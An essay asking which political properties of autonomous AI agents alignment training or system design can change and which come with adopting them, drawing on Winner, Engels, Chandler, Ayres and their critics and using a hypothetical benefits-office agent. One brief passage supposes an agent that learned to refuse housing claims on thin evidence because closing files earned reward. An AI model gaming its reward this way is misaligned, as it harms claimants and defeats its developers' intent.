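# Which properties of autonomous AI agents can alignment design change, and which come with adopting them?

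## AI agents, alignment training and the decision to adopt

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and permissions, which pursues a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Alone, such a model answers a prompt and stops. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding software that passes its output to a tool (a search engine, a database, a payment system), returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next step. This loop runs until the model's output marks the task as finished or the agent reaches a limit that the operator has set.

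Much of the work on making agents safe concerns the aims, refusals and honesty of the model in the middle of that loop. But in 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that the political effects of some technologies depend on their design, while others bring a particular form of authority however people design them, so the decisive choice is whether to adopt them. Agents might be like the second kind in some respects and not in others. A property of agents is political, in Winner's sense, if it affects arrangements of power and authority among people, such as who decides a case or who answers for a mistake.

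### An agent in a benefits office

A vendor might offer an AI agent to a public benefits office that pays housing support to people on low incomes. Caseworkers there now read each claim, check the stated income against payroll records, write to the claimant if a document is missing, and then grant or refuse the claim. The agent would do all of this.

Suppose an agent handling a claim opens the file, queries the payroll database, and finds higher wages there than on the form. It writes and sends a letter asking for a recent payslip. When the payslip arrives two weeks later, the agent works out that the claimant changed jobs in between, applies the income rules to the new wage, and records a decision. Nobody told it to ask for a payslip; it decided to do so based on its goal and the state of the file.

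An agent's permissions matter here as much as its intelligence. An agent with write access to the payments system can stop someone's rent payment, while the same agent with read-only access to the office's records can at most make recommendations.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results people can verify. METR also tracks progress by giving models tasks that people have done too, and grading each task's difficulty by how long the people took. Its original 2025 study found that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November. The tasks in the new suite are far longer and more open-ended, according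 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models did less well where the work called for judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on everyday tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

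Deciding claims involves both sorts of work. Matching a payslip to a payroll record has a right answer that anyone can check, but judging whether a claimant had a good excuse for reporting a new job late has no right answer, or at least none that a computer can confirm. An agent bought in December 2026 would probably be excellent at the first task and less reliable at the second, though agents are improving so quickly that no office should base its plans on that gap.

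### Four ways in which agents differ

The term "agent" covers everything from a program that sorts mail to one that runs a department. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science and identifies four dimensions of agents, each with graded levels. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the power to perceive and change the surroundings. Goal complexity concerns how many subgoals the agent must find, order and balance. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

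Autonomy most directly affects authority. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. In the table, the "principal" is the person or body the agent acts for, and the right-hand column applies the scale to the benefits office.

| Level | What the agent does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Copies a caseworker's decision into the file |
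| A.1 | Does a single task by itself, with the rest under direct oversight | Sorts incoming documents |
| A.2 | Does a range of tasks while the principal stays engaged, ready to take over | Checks incomes and drafts letters while a caseworker follows along |
| A.3 | Does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical determinations | Prepares the whole case, which a caseworker then grants or refuses |
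| A.4 | Does every task alone in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Decides ordinary claims and passes odd ones to staff |
| A.5 | Does every task without oversight or control | Decides all claims, with no one supervising |

The same model could sit in any of these rows. The office can move from A.3 to A.4, where a caseworker no longer handles an ordinary claimant's case, by changing a permission, without changing the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make the general point that the same underlying model can have very different efficacy profiles depending on its tools and the environment where people use it.

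Systems can also rank differently on different dimensions. Waymo's self-driving car is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but less general, since it only drives. Goal complexity makes oversight harder. People can check a summarising program by comparing its summaries with human ones, but an agent that trades off several aims over a long plan is much harder to grade.

Their efficacy scale fits the benefits office less well. It combines the size of an agent's impact with the kind of environment it acts in: simulated, "mediated" (the agent affects the world only through human intermediaries) or physical. An agent with write access to the payments system moves no physical objects, but its output can affect a family's rent money without going through a person. For public administration, whether a person has to act on the agent's output seems a better guide to the stakes than whether the agent acts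 physically.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that agents gain autonomy only as outside direction becomes rarer or weaker, which is nearly true by definition. In *Reckoning with AI Agents*, Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert report that panellists at a symposium at Oxford in the summer of 2025 thought much of an agent's usefulness comes from its autonomy, and that a rigid rule keeping a human in the loop often defeats the purpose of using one. These are opinions from one event, not measurements. But in the benefits office, for example, an agent saves little more than typing if a caseworker must reread the entire file before every decision.

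### Training, system design, adoption

Three kinds of choice determine what an agent does to the people around it, and different people usually make them.

**Alignment training** means the training choices that shape what a model aims at, refuses and values. In one common method, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many of these picks to train a second model to predict which answer a rater would prefer, and that prediction serves as a score. The main model then produces answers, the second model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the main model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

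This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes to collect more reward over time. The reward can come from people's opinions or from another source, such as whether a program the agent wrote passes its tests. The model learns to produce what scored well, which may not be what the developers intended.

Developers also write down the character they want a model to have. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has published its Model Spec. These documents cover, for instance, when a model should refuse a request and whose instructions take priority when a user and a business disagree. A written specification has no effect on a model until developers build training examples from it, or have a model grade answers against it and use the grades as rewards.

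In the benefits case, alignment training would influence how the agent handles a mismatch between the form and the payroll record. One model might tend to treat it as possible fraud, and another to check with the claimant first. The model's developer, not the office, made that choice, probably for thousands of customers at once.

**System design** covers the tools, permissions, approval steps and logs that people set up around a trained model. For example, the office and its vendor could let the agent grant claims by itself but hold every refusal until a caseworker signs it. This would change the claimant's position considerably without changing the model.

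**Adoption** is the decision about whether to use agents, for which tasks, and with how much authority. The head of the office, or the legislature above it, might let the agent decide claims, limit it to drafting letters, or decline to buy it.

The line between adoption and system design is not perfectly sharp. Giving the agent write access is a technical setting, but it also carries out a decision about authority. The decision to adopt determines whether an agent should handle claims at all, and system design determines how the agent then works.

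### How far adoption has gone

The US Census Bureau and the polling firm Gallup both track the use of AI at work, and their headline figures cover AI of every kind, not agents alone. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of American establishments use AI in some business function, the latest figure from the Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, as the bank Goldman Sachs cited it in December. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at between 17% and 20% during the preceding winter and spring, so growth has been fairly gradual.

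Lichtenberg also writes that "another 28.2%" expect to use AI within six months, which would put more than half of all establishments on course to use it by the summer of 2027. "Another" is almost certainly a slip, and the 28.2% must include establishments that already use AI. In the spring, the Bureau found that between 20% and 23% of businesses, including those already using AI, expected to use it six months later. Actual use has since come in 2.3 points above what firms predicted, which implies a prediction of 22.7%, within that range.

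Large firms use AI more, so the share of firms using it understates the share of people who work at such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

Surveys of workers give a similar picture. In August 2026, Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. About half (49%) said their organization had integrated AI, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

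All these figures count a clerk who has a chatbot tidy an email as a user of AI, just like a clerk who hands whole cases to an agent. The share of establishments that use agents is therefore at most 25%, and the share that has given agents authority over other people must be lower still. Most organizations have yet to make that decision. Gallup's 26% also suggests that AI can enter a workplace without anyone there having announced, or perhaps made, such a decision.

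### What would remain if training succeeded

If alignment training succeeded completely, every model would pursue exactly the goals its developers intended, refuse what they meant it to refuse, and deceive no one. Which politically important properties of agents would remain?

Whether alignment can succeed is an open and very important question, and current methods are imperfect, but it is separate from the question of which properties come with adopting agents. When discussion focuses on whether alignment can succeed, almost any complaint about agents can seem to be about training. Suppose a benefits agent learned in training that refused claims close faster, and closing files earned reward, so it now refuses whenever the evidence is thin. Better training would fix that. But even if the agent made every decision carefully and honestly, a claimant who lost housing support would still have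 no official who had weighed the case. And if offices across the country had bought the same model, a claimant who moved to another city would meet the same judgment there. Further training would not change these two facts, because they come from adopting the model and not from a defect in it.

Perfect training also leaves open whose aims the agent serves. A faithful agent working for a stingy ministry will be faithfully stingy.

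System design may be able to change a property that even perfect training would leave in place. For example, if a caseworker has to sign every refusal, an official has at least seen the case, though whether the caseworker has weighed it depends on how much time they have. A property is fixed if every available design that still does the job at a tolerable cost has it. An office that objects to a fixed property can avoid it only by not using agents for the task.

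## Winner's two kinds of political technology

People argued about which properties of a machine a designer could change, and which came with the decision to use it, long before AI agents were available. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, examined this question using bridges, farm machines, railways and nuclear reactors. His sense of politics covers a foreman's power and authority over a shift as well as a government's over a country.

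Winner opposed the view that technology itself doesn't matter, only the social or economic system around it. He thinks this view usefully corrects technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and then molds society to fit. Taken literally, though, it implies that once you have found the powerful people behind a machine, you have nothing left to learn from the machine. In the preface to a new edition of *The whale and the reactor*, which reprints the essay, Winner (2020) recalls that many social scientists at first dismissed his question as a blunder. By then he worried that the idea behind it had become a truism.

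### Designs that settle a dispute

Winner's famous example of a political effect that depends on design involves about two hundred low overpasses above the parkways of Long Island, New York. Some left as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb, too low for the twelve-foot buses of the time. Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads, bridges and parks between the 1920s and the 1970s, deliberately had them built that low, according to the Robert Caro biography that Winner relies on. White car owners could drive to Jones Beach, Moses's public park, while poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transit, had a much harder time getting there. Moses also vetoed a plan to extend the railway to the beach.

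Other scholars have since disputed this story, but it still illustrates the kind of case Winner had in mind. A higher overpass carries a road just as well and leaves room for buses. So if the overpasses kept people out, the cause was their height, and New York could have avoided this by building them higher, without giving up bridges.

A design can serve a political purpose while failing at its official one. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic molding machines at his Chicago reaper factory, at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines, which unskilled workers could run, made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process. McCormick scrapped them after three years. By then they had broken the union of skilled iron molders, as he had intended.

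A design can harm people without anyone intending it. American buses, buildings and sidewalks shut many disabled people out of public life, and Winner attributes this mostly to neglect. Engineers began to redesign these things after disabled people organized in the 1970s and made the problem visible, so here too the exclusion came from particular designs.

Winner's longest example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. Crews of pickers had walked each row three or four times, leaving unripe fruit for later. The harvester goes down the row once, cuts the plants, shakes the fruit loose and, in later models, sorts it electronically. Ordinary tomatoes could not withstand the shaking, so breeders produced tougher ones with less taste. The machine saved growers about five to seven dollars a ton.

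The mechanical tomato harvester cost more than $50,000, so it made sense only for a large farm. Winner reports that the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while total production rose substantially. He also reports that mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s.

*From Ketchup to California Cuisine* (Carlisle-Cummins, 2015) reports that 4,428 of 5,000 growers went out of business within five years of the machine's release. That is a higher starting point and a faster fall than Winner gives, but the 572 remaining growers are close to his 600. *The Farm Workers' Next Battle*, in The Nation, counts about 50,000 harvest workers in 1964 and 18,000 in 1972, which matches the figure of 32,000 lost jobs. By 1976 the workforce had climbed back to 27,000 because farmers were planting more tomatoes, so the 32,000 figure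 fits the low point in 1972 better than the late 1970s.

The harvester may not be the only cause of the job losses either. Growers had relied on guest workers from Mexico under the Bracero program. When rumors spread in 1963 that the program was ending, they feared losing 80% of their cheap picking labor, so they adopted the machine quickly. In one version of the story that Carlisle-Cummins relates, the industry would have moved to Mexico without the harvester, and many of the jobs would have been lost anyway.

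Winner blames the harvester's harm to small farmers on a long pattern of public agricultural research favoring big agribusiness, so that each breakthrough tended to help the same people. He found no one who thought the harvester was a plot against small farmers. Activists sued the university over the research in 1979, arguing that under federal law the money was meant to support family farming. They won at first but lost on appeal in 1989.

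The harvester is a slightly awkward example of a flexible technology. Winner says one can easily imagine a similar device with very different political consequences, but he also writes that the machines are "compatible only with a highly concentrated form of tomato growing." If an engineer could have built a small, cheap harvester, a design choice drove out the small growers. Otherwise, their trouble began when California's tomato industry adopted mechanical harvesting at all. Winner doesn't describe such a small machine, and it is hard to classify the harvester without knowing whether one was feasible.

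### Technologies that bring an order with them

Winner's stronger claim is that some technologies leave designers no such room. He calls a technology inherently political if it requires, or is strongly compatible with, a particular arrangement of power. He argues that choosing such a technology means choosing a form of political life, and he added "unalterably" to this claim in the 1986 reprint of *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*

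Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, gave a classic statement of the claim in *On Authority*, a short polemic he wrote in 1872 against anarchists who wanted to abolish authority altogether. He takes authority to mean that one person's will prevails over another's. He asks whether authority would be gone if the revolution had already happened and the workers owned the factories.

Engels gives the example of a steam-powered cotton mill, where cotton goes through at least six operations to become thread, mostly in different rooms. If the spinners came and went as they liked, the engine would sometimes run while rooms were empty, and one room would run out of cotton while another piled it up. He concludes that everyone has to keep the same hours, whether the workers or a capitalist runs the mill. Railways need the same discipline because trains could collide if they didn't run at precise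 times. On a ship in danger, everyone's life depends on instant obedience to one person.

Winner makes Engels sound more authoritarian than he was. In Winner's summary, mill workers must submit to the people in charge of the factory, and both railways and ships need an "imperious authority." But Engels allows that the workers in each room of the mill might settle their daily questions by majority vote, and that a railway could run under a committee that carries out the majority's decisions. In Engels's account, only the ship needs obedience to a single will.

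In the mill, the steam engine requires a decision about working hours that binds everyone, but it leaves open who makes that decision. A technology can require authority without determining who holds it, and many arguments about inherently political technologies conflate the need for authority with the question of who holds it.

Engels thought workers could escape the mill's discipline by giving up the mill, though he did not recommend it. Wanting to abolish authority in large-scale industry, he wrote, amounts to wanting to destroy the power loom and go back to the spinning wheel. Marx seems to have disagreed. In *Capital*, as Winner reads it, he argued that mechanization would make the factory's hierarchy obsolete but that capitalism kept reproducing it. If two such close collaborators could disagree about what came with the machines and what came with their owners, a quick look at the machines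 will not settle the question.

Winner's clearest case is the atom bomb. He argues that it is so lethal that the people who control it must form a centralized, rigid chain of command, closed to any influence that might make its behavior unpredictable. This holds whatever the country's form of government or the character of its rulers. A democracy that owns such weapons therefore has an authoritarian organization inside it and has to stop those habits from spreading. People now make a related argument about guarding the most dangerous AI models. Winner's case is convincing partly because it is so extreme. Nobody wants a nuclear launch to depend on a vote, and no milder version of the bomb would do the same job.

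Railways are a harder case. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued in *The Visible Hand* (1977) that railways, and later the electricity, chemical and other industries, required large, centralized hierarchies of professional managers, and that the small family firms that had dominated business until then could not cope. Chandler, Whaples and Betts (1995), in *The railroads*, explain how this came about. On the earliest lines, horses pulled the cars, and a railway could often let other people run wagons on its rails, as a canal or a turnpike did. Steam locomotives were so much faster that somebody had to control every movement from a single headquarters to prevent accidents, especially in the United States, where nearly all railways had only one line of track. For a while managers also tried hauling cars that belonged to local merchants, but coordinating the cars and the payments proved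 extremely difficult.

The need for central control grew with the trains' speed, and it was greater on a single track, where trains running in opposite directions share the rails. A company can add track if it has the money. A company whose headquarters decides when each train may move also need not be steeply hierarchical in every other respect, such as pay or the hiring of managers. Chandler's evidence is strongest for central control of traffic and weakens as the claim extends to the organization of the whole firm.

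### Plutonium and the police

Winner also discussed nuclear power, an example that was still undecided when he wrote. A uranium reactor produces plutonium, which can also be used as fuel. The plutonium is very hard to steal while it is mixed with the other waste, which is so radioactive that handling it requires massive lead containers. Recycling the plutonium into new fuel means separating it from that waste. Once separated, it needs no heavy shielding, and a few people could carry away enough for a bomb.

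Ayres (1975), in *Policing Plutonium*, asked what this would do to civil liberties in the United States. The industry would have to vet its workers, because its bookkeeping allowed an error of 0.5% and a patient employee could take plutonium in amounts too small to show up. As an example of where vetting could lead, Ayres described the Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma, where workers had to take lie-detector tests with questions about whether they belonged to the union, had talked to reporters or had had affairs with colleagues. Those who refused ended up in menial jobs.

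Outside the plants, Ayres expected the police to use informers and wiretaps against groups that might want plutonium. If someone did steal some, he expected house-to-house searches of entire cities and perhaps martial law. Judges would probably allow all this. American courts often decide whether a search is reasonable by weighing the need for it against the invasion of privacy, and the need to find a nuclear bomb will nearly always outweigh the invasion of privacy.

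Ayres wanted the government to weigh the loss of civil liberties before it licensed plutonium recycling. Before recycling starts, he argued, the risk of theft is hypothetical, and a legislature can still decide whether the energy is worth that loss. Once the plutonium exists, refusing to protect it would be irresponsible.

Ayres based this forecast on court decisions because he had no country with widespread plutonium recycling to observe. He also mentions that the industry might have softened the conflict by "spiking" the plutonium with highly radioactive material to make it harder to steal, or by grouping its plants together in nuclear parks. Winner leaves out these designs, which would cost more but threaten liberties less. They weaken the case for calling the surveillance unavoidable, because whether it could be avoided depended partly on how much people would pay for electricity.

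### Required or compatible, internal or external

Winner distinguishes a stronger and a weaker claim about inherently political technologies. The stronger claim is that a technology *requires* certain social conditions, much as a car requires wheels. The weaker claim is that it is only *strongly compatible* with them. His example of the weaker claim is solar power. Its advocates argued that solar equipment is best built in small units spread over many places, and that local communities can understand and run it themselves. They thought solar power suited an egalitarian democracy, but did not think it required one.

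Two degrees may be too few. *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026) describes a finer scale by Jenny Davis, who studies affordances, meaning what a thing makes easy or hard for its users to do. On her scale, an object can demand or refuse an action, but also request, encourage, discourage or merely allow it. Its effect can differ between users, as when a low overpass allows cars but refuses buses.

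Winner also distinguishes social conditions by where they hold. *Internal* conditions are relations among the people who run the technology, such as that between a ship's captain and crew. *External* conditions hold in the society around it. In the benefits office, whether caseworkers end up taking orders from whoever configures the agent is an internal question, while whether claimants across the country lose the means to contest a decision is an external one.

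Together the two distinctions give four boxes. Winner places Engels's mill and railways in one and the solar advocates in another, and the remaining examples are placed according to the claims made about them.

| | Required | Strongly compatible |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal** | Discipline in the mill, on the railway and aboard ship (Engels); the bomb's chain of command (Winner); vetting of plutonium workers (Ayres); managers' hierarchy on the railways, in Chandler's view | Managers' hierarchy on the railways, as far as Winner thinks the evidence goes |
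| **External** | Wiretaps, mass searches and martial law to protect plutonium (Ayres) | Solar power and local democracy, in its advocates' view |

The railways appear twice because Winner does not fully accept Chandler's conclusion that they "demanded" a managerial hierarchy. Winner says that many large technological systems are highly compatible with central control, but leaves open whether they need it. He mentions Swedish car factories where teams organized the assembly and Yugoslav plants under workers' management, which people often cited as evidence that such systems don't need it. Historians can show that nearly every successful railway had a hierarchy, but this doesn't prove that a railway without one must fail, since perhaps nobody with enough money wanted to try.

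The distinction between internal and external is also hard to maintain. Winner writes that Americans had long assumed that authority inside a company has little effect on public life. But he cites a study of American business leaders who had come to see the corporation as the model for the rest of society and were impatient with the principle of one man, one vote. He calls such findings "far from conclusive," and they are, since executives might hold these views whatever machines their companies used. The worry is still reasonable, because people who spend their working lives under one kind of authority may come to expect it elsewhere.

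### What practical necessity means

When Winner says that a technology requires something, he means that the technology won't work without it in practice, even if doing without it is logically possible. A railway with three rival headquarters, each sending out trains as it pleased, is conceivable, but its trains would collide and kill people unless they ran slowly enough to stop whenever they met.

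That second possibility matters because a railway that runs slowly still works. In these arguments, "work" usually means working at a certain speed, cost and level of safety, and somebody has chosen those standards. The pipelines and refineries Chandler described needed central management if their owners wanted the enormous savings of scale. An owner content with smaller savings might have had more freedom in how to run them.

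Winner says that what a technology requires is "not solely" an empirical question. To settle whether a ship needs a single captain, we would have to weigh claims of practical necessity against other moral claims, such as the idea that sailors should have a part in commanding the ship. Longo and Coeckelbergh treat the conditions in Winner's essay as objective facts that an outside observer can describe. That works well for the bomb but less well for the railway, where what is required depends on how much delay or expense people will accept for the sake of something else they value.

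Winner warns that people rarely do this weighing in practice. In societies that depend on large technical systems, any reason other than practical necessity begins to look idealistic and out of date. Someone makes a case for liberty, justice or equality, and the reply is, "Fine, but that's no way to run a railroad." The reply sounds like a technical finding and often contains one, but it also assumes that running the railroad smoothly matters more than what the other person asked for. A claimant who wants to speak to the official who decided her case may hear that the office could never clear its backlog that way. This may well be true, but the head of the office can't tell from the size of the backlog whether it should decide the matter.

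Winner goes further, and writes that calling a technology inherently political often means that reasons of practical necessity have tended to eclipse other reasons. This is surprising in an essay that tells readers to pay attention to the technologies themselves. On this reading, a technology is intractable partly because of how people argue about it, and they can argue differently. The bomb would still count as inherently political, since almost any set of values supports keeping tight control of it, but the railways might not.

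Ayres's point about timing also applies here. Winner grants that nothing people build is "required" in an absolute sense. But once nuclear plants are running, arguments for adapting society to them arise on their own, and in time those who resist look like "dreamers and fools." The people making these arguments need not be cynical, because once the plutonium exists, they are mostly right.

### "Yes or no," or which features

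Winner distinguishes two choices that affect who gains and loses power from a technology. The first is a simple "yes or no" choice about whether to develop and adopt it. He lists disputes over food additives, pesticides, highways, dams and nuclear reactors, and says that the reasons for and against adoption can matter as much as the reasons for an important new law. The second choice comes after a yes and concerns the features of the design. For example, a power company with permission for a new line must still decide where to run it and what the towers will look like, and an organization that has decided to install computers must still decide which programs to run and who gets access.

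Choices about features can matter a great deal. Some years after growers adopted the tomato harvester, manufacturers added an electronic sorter, which did work that people riding on the machine had done. According to The Nation, the California Assembly's research office projected that the sorter would displace at least 7,500 farm workers in its first year of wide use. Winner also cites the historian David Noble, who compared two ways of automating machine tools. With record/playback, a skilled machinist makes a part once while the machine records the movements. With numerical control, the machine follows a program that someone in an office can write. The two methods use similar electronics and mechanics, but the choice between them affects how much power machinists keep on the shop floor.

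The kind of technology determines which of the two choices deserves more attention. Winner says that if it is flexible, we should look at the people who can influence its design, because they determine what it will do to everyone else. If it is intractable, the initial choice to adopt it is decisive, because no alternative design or social system, capitalist or socialist, would make a significant difference.

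For the benefits office, the "yes or no" choice is whether to adopt AI agents, and the choices about features include both alignment training and system design. The office should therefore argue about an intractable property before it signs the contract.

Even with a flexible technology, it is better to decide early. Winner thinks people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology. After that they buy equipment, invest money and form habits, until the flexibility is gone for all practical purposes. He compares this to founding a state, where a few early decisions set the framework for generations. A property can therefore be hard to change today either because no other design was ever possible, or because another design was possible and people built the wrong one. The two cases look much the same to an office stuck with the property, but the next office to buy the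 technology can still choose the other design, if there is one.

### Mixed cases

Winner thought that some technologies combine both kinds. He calls his position "both/and," and says that within a single system of communication or transportation some aspects may be flexible while others are completely intractable. A railway, for example, has to run its trains to a common timetable, but its owners can be shareholders, a state or the people who work on it.

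Winner also disagreed with some supporters of solar power, who believed the technology was intrinsically democratic. He expected its social effects to depend on the particular hardware and the institutions people built around it. He thought supporters of nuclear power were "dead wrong" to believe that better reactors and waste disposal could fix its harmful effects on society. He allowed that engineers might manage some of the health and safety risks, but he was concerned with how society would have to change to live with plutonium.

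A claim that a technology requires a certain kind of authority also has to specify what people are using it for. Winner writes that a ship at sea may well need one captain and an obedient crew, but a ship parked at the dock needs only a caretaker. The ship is the same in both places, but at sea it can meet storms far from help. An AI agent that sorts a benefits office's incoming mail might need little more than a caretaker, even if the same agent would need a quite different kind of authority over it once it began deciding claims.

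## Objections to fixed politics, and a test for it

Sociologists have disputed Winner's essay since the 1980s. Some of their objections concern only the overpasses on Long Island. Others, if correct, would mean that no technology comes with a fixed arrangement of power, so an office could always remove whatever it disliked about AI agents by changing their design.

### The evidence about the overpasses

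*Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges 1999) re-examines the evidence that Moses built his bridges low to keep buses out. Caro's biography relies on two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, said that Moses had told him to build them too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, said that he had measured eleven feet of clearance at the curb, decades after the bridges were built, and immediately inferred the motive from that. Shapiro is therefore the only direct witness to the order, and Joerges found no earlier source for it.

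Another explanation for the low bridges is that American parkways had excluded buses and trucks since the nineteenth century, because planners meant them as long parks for pleasure drives. Joerges knows of one exception, the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, which opened to buses only after heated debate. Engineers told him that paying for higher bridges would have made no sense, since buses could not use the road anyway. People could also reach Long Island's beaches by ordinary roads. Jones Beach still stayed white, and in 1951 Moses wrote to the mayor that low-income families were going to Coney Island instead because of an 80-cent fare.

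This makes it doubtful that the height of the bridges kept many people away. It does less to clear Moses, who also vetoed the railway branch to the beach. A ban on buses also excludes people without cars, and low bridges make such a ban harder to reverse, because a legislature could repeal the rule quickly but would then have to rebuild two hundred bridges before buses could pass.

Who is right about the overpasses hardly matters to the question of fixed politics, because Winner used them to illustrate a *flexible* technology. If the whole story were false, he would need another example of a design that settles a dispute, but his examples of fixed politics (the bomb, the mill and the ship) would be unaffected.

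### Who authorizes it, and who describes it

In a later reply to critics, *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), Joerges doubts Winner's claims about any technical artifact, not only the bridges. He thinks the power people find in built things comes from authorization, meaning who owns a thing, who may use it, and who may speak for it. These rights change over the thing's lifetime while its shape stays the same. He grants that physical form can constrain people directly, but only rarely and in "the most trivial senses." For example, a wall stops someone on foot but not someone in a tank.

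Much of this fits AI agents well. An agent's refusal of a housing claim has force because the law treats the office's decisions as binding and the bank acts on them. The same text would have no force if a stranger had generated it at home with the same model.

But Winner's claim about the bomb already concerns authorization, since a chain of command is a set of rules about who may order a launch. Joerges is right that these rules do not come from the warhead itself, but that does not explain why no country with nuclear weapons lets local commanders vote on using them. The obvious explanation is what would happen if the wrong person fired one. Joerges does not argue against this explanation, and he mentions inherently political technologies only in a footnote. He also admits that it is "peculiarly difficult" to give specific examples of buildings that fail to control people as their designers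 intended.

Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, replied to Joerges in the same issue of the journal. They printed a timetable for buses to Jones Beach, and had considered publishing it alone as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published." But they thought neither the timetable nor Joerges's history could settle the matter. They compared the story to an urban legend, which people keep retelling and changing no matter what anyone finds out.

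They argue that what an artifact does depends on how people describe it, and that no description is final. In a phrase Joerges quotes with approval, technology "does and does not have politics." Woolgar had made the argument against Winner in an earlier paper, which Joerges summarizes. Winner picks one outcome, the exclusion of poor and Black New Yorkers, and calls it the effect of the bridges, but people disagree about what the outcome was and whether the bridges or something around them produced it.

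This kind of disagreement could easily arise at the benefits office. The vendor might describe its agent as an assistant that recommends refusals, but a caseworker who approves two hundred of those recommendations a day might say that the agent decides. If the law gives claimants extra rights when a machine decides their case, whether they get those rights depends on which description a court accepts.

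As an argument against fixed politics, however, this is too broad. It applies equally to every artifact (Woolgar and Keith Grint had already argued along these lines about guns), so it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether reactors leave a society less freedom than bicycles do. People can describe a warhead as a deterrent, a crime or a waste of money, but it needs guarding whichever description they choose. Joerges makes a related objection about practice. People who have to do something about an actual bridge must agree with politicians, experts and users on some version of the facts, and a permanently ambivalent version is usually no use to them.

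### Bicycles, child workers and boilers

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) make the more easily checked claim that artifacts have *interpretative flexibility*. They mean that different groups understand the same artifact differently, and that engineers can design it in different ways, with no single possible or best design. Their main example is the early bicycle.

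On the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s and 1880s, the pedals turned the front wheel directly, so each turn moved the rider forward by one circumference of the wheel. The Rudge Ordinary of 1892 had a 56-inch wheel, which covered about 14.7 feet per turn. Young, athletic men wanted speed, so manufacturers built bigger wheels for them. But the rider sat almost directly above the center of the wheel, and a large stone in the road could throw him over the handlebars. Women and older men saw the same bicycle mainly as dangerous, which led other manufacturers to lower the front wheel and move the saddle back.

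The air-filled tire divided people in a similar way. Some engineers thought it would cure vibration, and others thought it would make bicycles faster. A reviewer at a cycle exhibition feared it would slip on muddy roads and thought its ugliness alone would stop it from catching on.

Pinch and Bijker know that part of their claim is trivial. The sociologist Michael Mulkay had pointed out that it is easy to show that a television means different things in different settings, but much harder to show that people disagree about what counts as a *working* television. Pinch and Bijker think the bicycle meets the harder standard, because different ideas of its purpose led to physically different machines.

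This is good evidence that wheel size was flexible, but not that every property of every technology is. All the bicycles in the story were powered by their riders' legs, however people interpreted them. To refute Winner's claim about the bomb in the same way, someone would have to describe a nuclear weapon that a country could safely leave unguarded. Doherty, Coombs and Loan-Clarke, in *A Re-conceptualisation of the Interpretive Flexibility of Information Technologies*, complain that later work in this tradition focused almost entirely on people and neglected how a system's technical characteristics might limit their interpretations of it.

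In *Democratic Rationalization*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg uses the bicycle to argue that technical criteria don't fully determine a design. Several designs will usually solve a problem, and people choose between them for social reasons. If so, a manager who says that modern machinery requires obedient workers is describing the machinery that managers chose. Feenberg thinks the assembly line counts as progress only where bosses need to control people who have no stake in the output. A cooperative whose members disciplined themselves would have looked for other ways to raise productivity.

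People may also change their minds about what the problem is. The French telephone company designed its Minitel terminal to give households access to databases, but many people used it to chat anonymously with strangers.

In Feenberg's most useful examples, people claimed that a technology required something, and the requirement later disappeared. In 1844 the British Parliament debated a bill to limit the working hours of women and children. Factory owners treated child labor as a technical requirement, since builders had designed the machines for children to operate. They predicted that the bill would bring poverty, unemployment and defeat by foreign competitors. After the regulators won, factories worked their adult employees more intensively, and children went to school. These children later entered the labor market with more skill and discipline, and engineers came to design machines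 for workers with both.

The other case is the steamboat boiler. American boilers often exploded, and in 1816 the city of Philadelphia asked experts how to build safer ones. Shipowners protested that safer designs cost too much. Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852, by which time about 5,000 people had died in steamboat accidents. The accident rate then fell sharply, thanks to fairly simple changes such as thicker walls and safety valves. Feenberg says nobody now thinks of the thicker wall as an expensive extra, because a boiler without it is no longer considered a proper boiler. He calls the standards that people build into a technology in this way its *technical code*.

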